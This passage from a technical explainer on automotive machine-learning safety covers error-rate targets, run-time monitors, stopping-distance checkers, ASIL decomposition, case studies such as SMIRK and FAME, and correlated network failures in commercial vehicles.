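Their targets may also conflict. In a proof-of-concept example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the software that checks whether the car is on a suitable road must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one mistake in ten hours. It must also give at least five results a second. At that minimum rate, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours, so the 99% target would allow 1,800 mistakes where the other target allows only one.

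ISO replied that the uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements. This is a convincing argument against a single number, since a limit that suits a battery estimator would make no sense for a pedestrian detector. But it doesn't explain how developers should get from an acceptable accident rate for the car to an acceptable error rate for one network. Werling and colleagues make this criticism, saying that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done this step under the older standards, while ISO 21448 is vague about how to do it.

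BMW's method starts with accident statistics. In an example with made-up figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated car has to injure people less often by a chosen margin. Engineers then measure each component's errors and use simulations to calculate how often those errors would combine to injure someone.

Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same figure by testing only whether the car stops, without checking each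 sensor, would require about 100,000 successful stops.

The saving is large, but it depends on the camera, lidar and radar failing independently, which the researchers assume because the sensors work differently. If some condition, such as heavy spray, made all three miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the car would fail ten times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a case.

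An ISO project on this problem, listed as DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), started in June 2026. It will produce a technical report, which can offer methods and example figures but cannot impose a limit. Until regulators set a limit, each carmaker will have to propose its own and persuade an assessor or approval authority to accept it.

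## Run-time monitors and fallbacks around machine learning

Many developers use a neural network in a safety function without fully trusting it, so they add a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the network during operation and can limit or replace its output. The monitor is usually much simpler than the network, so engineers can specify, review and test it with established methods. When the monitor rejects the network's output, a fallback takes over, such as a conventional controller or an automatic stop.

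### Three patterns in TR 5469

Clause 10 of TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, recommends a design that tolerates a model's failures over one that relies only on improving the model. It describes three patterns, which developers can combine:

| Pattern | Inputs | Decision rule | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a backup | The model's input, output or internal values | Switch if any of these looks abnormal or unsafe | The model's output or the backup's | The monitor misses the fault, reacts too late or raises a false alarm |
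| Limiting the output | The model's output and the state of the equipment | Replace any output outside the safe range | An output within the range | The range is wrong, or so narrow that the model adds nothing |
| Voting | The outputs of several models | Take the majority or combine the outputs | One agreed output | Several models make the same mistake |

If a neural network sets the feed rate in a plant, the backup could be an ordinary controller or a closed valve. The monitor that triggers the switch to the backup may also be a trained model, but developers then have to justify its independence from the model it checks.

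Checking each input against its own limits is a poor test of whether the data resemble the training data. The training data may include many readings of 80 °C and many of 6 bar but none of both together, and nobody has tested the network's answer for that combination. The network's own confidence score is also unreliable, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. Whatever the monitor checks, it has to react early enough for the backup to reach a safe state.

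A fixed output range suits a valve that moves almost instantly, but a car needs time to slow from 90 to 50 km/h when a monitor commands it. For equipment with momentum, the permitted range has to depend on the current speed and position. TR 5469 suggests methods from control theory that calculate whether conventional control could still keep the equipment out of danger.

Voting is simple for yes-or-no answers, but three networks that predict where a lane runs will give three slightly different curves, with no majority. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, handles this case with a primary system that predicts the lane, a guardian that checks whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback that makes its own prediction. The car uses the fallback's prediction only if the guardian rejects the primary's.

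Suppose each of the three fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The result is wrong if the primary and the guardian both fail, or if the fallback fails together with exactly one of them:

P(wrong) = ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

Mobileye's theorem uses the same formula as two-out-of-three voting and applies only if the failures are independent. If each system independently fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. But if a tenth of those failures affect all three systems at once, the combination fails about 100 times in a million.

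### A planner and a stopping-distance checker

Suppose a learned planner proposes a speed for a car, and a conventional checker accepts the speed only if the car could stop within the clear distance ahead. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

The reaction time here is the system's own, including the time the brakes take to build up pressure. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², a car at 90 km/h (25 m/s) needs 12.5 + 52.1 = 64.6 metres. If only 60 metres are clear, the checker rejects the proposal and substitutes the highest speed that fits the clear distance D:

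v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

For 60 metres this gives 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. On a wet road the car might manage only 4 m/s², and the limit falls:

| Clear distance | Highest speed on a dry road | Highest speed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 26 km/h |

An extra second of delay, like the pause in Uber's test car, would reduce the maximum speed from which a car could stop within 60 metres on a dry road from 86 to 69 km/h.

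The checker must act before the car reaches an unsafe speed. If the car is already travelling at 90 km/h when the checker detects only 60 metres of clear road ahead, even full braking will not stop it in time. The checker must therefore repeat the calculation many times a second and allow for how far the car will travel before the next check.

Reviewers can check these formulas in full, unlike the planner's weights. But the formulas can give an unsafe limit if their inputs are wrong. If the checker uses dry-road values on a wet road, it will accept 86 km/h where the limit should be 72 km/h.

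### What ASIL decomposition would require

Suppose the requirement that the car can always stop within the clear distance is rated ASIL D. With a B(D) + B(D) split, developers would again face the problem of developing a learned model to ASIL B. They can avoid it with a D(D) + QM(D) split, which assigns the whole ASIL D requirement to the checker.

Besides the two formulas, the ASIL D part then includes the sensors and software that measure the clear distance, the estimate of the road's grip, and the connection to the brakes. The planner and the checker must also be independent, because an error in a shared speed signal could make both wrong. If the signal reads 86 km/h when the car is travelling at 95, the checker accepts the speed for a clear distance of 60 metres, although the car needs 71 metres to stop.

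The checker can also create a hazard by braking hard without reason, as in the earlier ASIL D motorway example. Developers therefore have to guard against false interventions as well as missed ones.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building the separation into the network itself, with a separate encoder for each kind of sensor, so that the car can keep driving if one sensor degrades. They compare this to redundant channels under ISO 26262, but leave how to verify the encoders' independence to future work. The implementation they outline converts the lidar data to match the camera image, then processes both with a single network. A fault in that network could therefore affect the processing of both, so the design is useful against a broken sensor but is a weak basis for decomposition.

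### When planner and checker use the same perception

The clear distance is the hardest input to make independent. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 60 metres ahead, but the camera network misses them and reports 150 metres clear. The planner keeps the car at 80 km/h, from which it needs 52 metres to stop. If the checker uses the same report, it correctly compares 52 with 150 and accepts the speed until the car hits the pedestrian. If the checker had its own radar, and the radar detected the pedestrian, the checker would order braking after another 8 metres, when the clear distance had fallen to 52 metres, and the car would just stop in time.

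The chance that both miss the pedestrian is:

P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(checker misses, given that the planner has missed)

If the planner misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and an independent checker misses one in 100, both miss one in a million. If they share their perception, the checker misses every pedestrian that the planner misses, so it adds no protection against this failure. Tests of the checker on ordinary pedestrians won't reveal the problem, so developers have to test it on the pedestrians that the planner missed.

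*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar failure in software that processed a satellite catalogue. Two checking programs imported the same table of constants, so comparing their results could not reveal a misinterpreted status code. The errors were found only on a second pass through the data, partly by reading the catalogue's own definitions. A planner and checker that share a pedestrian detector have the same weakness, because their agreement is not evidence that the road is clear.

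Separate sensors help, but they can also be wrong. People reflect radar weakly, and metal objects that are harmless to drive over can reflect it strongly, so a radar checker may miss some pedestrians and brake for manhole covers.

### SMIRK, a monitor that rejected pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian.

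SMIRK brakes only after several checks. Radar must detect an object that the car would reach within four seconds, and a neural network must recognise a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly detector must then accept the image, and the detection must pass simple rules that reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The anomaly detector is a second neural network that compresses and reconstructs the part of the image showing the object. It reconstructs familiar objects well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those in the training data.

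The anomaly detector is meant to keep the car from braking for things that are not people. When it rejects an image, the car does not brake. The researchers chose this design because they judged that a driver could brake for a pedestrian the system had missed, but could do nothing about a false stop.

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on separate images. These are the results for objects within 80 metres:

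| Error | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The network alone exceeded the project's 0.1% limit for false detections, and the anomaly detector brought the rate well below that limit. But the detector added nine missed pedestrians for every false detection it removed. Within 50 metres, the miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the project's generous limit of 7%.

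More than 90% of the additional misses involved male pedestrians, and the only adult man in these images was a construction worker, a figure that did not appear in the training images. The anomaly detector probably worked as its designers intended and rejected a person as an unfamiliar object. This is a serious weakness in any monitor that responds to unfamiliar data by doing nothing.

The complete system did better in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker. It braked every time, at the first opportunity, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In 13 further tests with the cubes, cones and other simple shapes, the system never braked. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the researchers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

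SMIRK is mainly useful as a worked example that anyone can inspect. Its results don't carry over to real roads, where a car encounters many pedestrians and thousands of kinds of object. The same trade-off would be much harder to defend in a driverless car, which has no driver to brake for the people the monitor rejects.

### FAME, a monitor with a written rule

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor, FAME, that uses a written rule instead of a second neural network to check a pedestrian detector's output. Once the detector has classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The researchers wrote the rule in a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it. FAME used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

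They tested it in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones, which included rain, fog, low sun and partly hidden pedestrians:

| Runs | Detector failures | Failures the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | Not the purpose of these runs | – | 0 |
| 100 difficult | 31 | 29 (93.5%) | Not reported |

In one run, with glare from the low sun in the camera, the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

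With only 31 failures in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one ordinary run in 28, which would be intolerable if each alarm made the car brake. The test is also partly circular, because the researchers used the monitor's own rule to define a detector failure. They counted alarms and did not measure whether the car would have stopped in time.

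In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because it has a record of what every object really is, but a car on the road would need another sensor or detector to reveal the mistake. The car would also need one to reveal a pedestrian the detector never finds, since the original rule starts only after a detection.

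Yang and Wang suggest that a monitor like FAME, built to ASIL B, could support an ASIL D function under decomposition. The neural network would then also have to meet ASIL B. The monitor also can't meet the original requirement alone, because it can't find a pedestrian by itself. It fits ISO 26262 better as a fault-detection mechanism, and the developers would have to justify its diagnostic coverage.

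### Unfamiliar images and missed people

Many monitors try to detect "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, treats this as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data, and the model's speed and outputs. One reason is that a network doesn't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. For example, it may find every person in an unusual scene but miss someone half-hidden in an ordinary one.

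Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured the difference. They trained a monitor on images labelled by whether a widely used detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if the two don't match. The test used 2,693 everyday photographs containing people. With the alarm threshold set for 5% false alarms, these are the shares of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted:

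| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution methods | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| The new monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The standard methods barely helped with ordinary photographs. The new monitor helped considerably, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. The monitor's advantage also shrank in bad weather, when a car most needs it. Across six kinds of unusual image, from paintings to bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%.

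These photographs include crowds and people who appear tiny, so the results overstate how many pedestrians a car would miss. The comparison between monitors is more informative than the absolute numbers. The new monitor also has to run a second large network for every image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this causes.

*TRIM* (2026), a study of run-time monitoring for lidar detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. The method instead monitors the network's internal activity over time.

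### Fast alarms or few false ones

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but leaves less time to react. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) quantifies both effects, using the worst-case average delay between a car entering an unfamiliar situation and the alarm, and the average time between false alarms.

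Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of images, the rate in Zimmermann and colleagues' test, and a camera takes ten images a second. Designers could require several flagged images in a row before the car reacts. If the errors were independent, the results would be:

| Flagged images required | Average time to a false alarm | Time needed to raise an alarm | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
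| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4 m |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 11 m |
| 5 | 94 hours | 0.5 seconds | 18 m |

But errors in successive images are not independent, so false alarms would be much more frequent than the last two rows show. Even one false alarm every 94 hours would be too many if the car made an emergency stop each time, though it might be acceptable if the car only slowed slightly.

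### Networks that make the same mistakes

Developers who rely on voting, or on one network to check another, need the two to fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often don't. The mathematicians' explanation, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, is that some inputs are hard for every version. If the chance of failure varies from input to input, then for two separately developed versions:

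P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

Suppose 1% of images are hard, perhaps because they show dark clothing at night. Each of two networks misses the pedestrian in a tenth of the hard images, independently of the other, and never in the rest. Each then fails on one image in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all images, both would fail on one image in a million. Because both fail only on hard images, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all images, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

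Buying the networks from different companies may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and test software, warns that companies train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and use the same tests. It cites one study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors, and another in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable. It concludes that developers should measure the correlation and measure it again after every update.

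That evidence comes from language models, and camera networks may behave differently. For image classifiers, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and two colleagues found in 2021 that errors became less correlated as training methods and data differed more. This supports TR 5469's advice to vary the training data, labelling rules, problem formulation and sensors, as well as the development team. Under TR 5469, developers who claim that redundant networks have no common-cause failures should also support the claim with verification, validation and simulation.

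Nogueira and colleagues point out that good programs with correlated failures can be more reliable as a group than poor programs that fail independently. A carmaker should therefore not replace a good detector with a bad one just because the bad one makes different mistakes.

### How current vehicles pair the two

Several companies now combine a learned driving system with a separate check. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its version in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A validation layer in the car checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent but also says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it differs from the simple, conventional checker in the stopping-distance example.

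The validation layer may not be fully independent of Waymo's main model. An earlier Waymo post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), says that one part of that model produces both the proposed paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the model's perception could affect both the paths and the check on them. Neither post says whether the layer has its own perception. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which is strong evidence for the safety of the whole system but doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

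The Mercedes-Benz CLA has a more conventional design. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the software, an end-to-end AI system does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and keeps the car within defined limits. The driver must still supervise, which provides a human fallback that Waymo's taxis lack. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing for driverless taxis, with independent safety checks alongside the company's Alpamayo driving model.

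GM's *Compound AI* describes a closer combination, which keeps end-to-end training but adds constraints, basic physics and road rules. GM says a pure end-to-end system is harder to validate because its internal workings are hard to interpret. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." These companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since some of their rivals rely on a single end-to-end model, but it is consistent with the evidence that networks can be confidently wrong.

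### When a monitor is too strict

TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using machine learning. The stopping-distance checker could easily do this on a motorway. Suppose the car follows another at 120 km/h with a gap of 60 metres. If the checker treats the car ahead as a stationary obstacle, it requires 109 metres and slows the car to 86 km/h. Other drivers would then move into the growing gap and the checker would slow the car again, so it would determine the car's speed however well the planner had learned to drive in traffic.

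A better rule accounts for the distance the car ahead also needs to stop. If that car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 69 metres before it stops, so the following car needs a gap of only 40 metres and the checker accepts the planner's 60-metre gap. Mobileye's published safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses a rule of this kind. The rule adds an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake, which fails if that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once.

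Supporters of strict monitors can answer that a slow car is better than one whose safety nobody can demonstrate. This argument is convincing for a delivery robot on a pavement, but less so for a car on a motorway, where unexpected braking is dangerous. Frequent interventions would also pressure developers to loosen the limits until the monitor rarely acts, and it might then fail to act when needed.

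Designers can reduce the conflict by matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. For example, the checker could slow the car gently when the stricter rule fails and brake hard only when the less strict one does. Most false alarms would then cause a short delay instead of an emergency stop. To judge whether the limits are right, an assessor would need to know how often the monitor intervenes, how many of those interventions are necessary and how many dangerous outputs it lets through. Neither Waymo's two posts nor NVIDIA's announcement about the CLA gives these figures.
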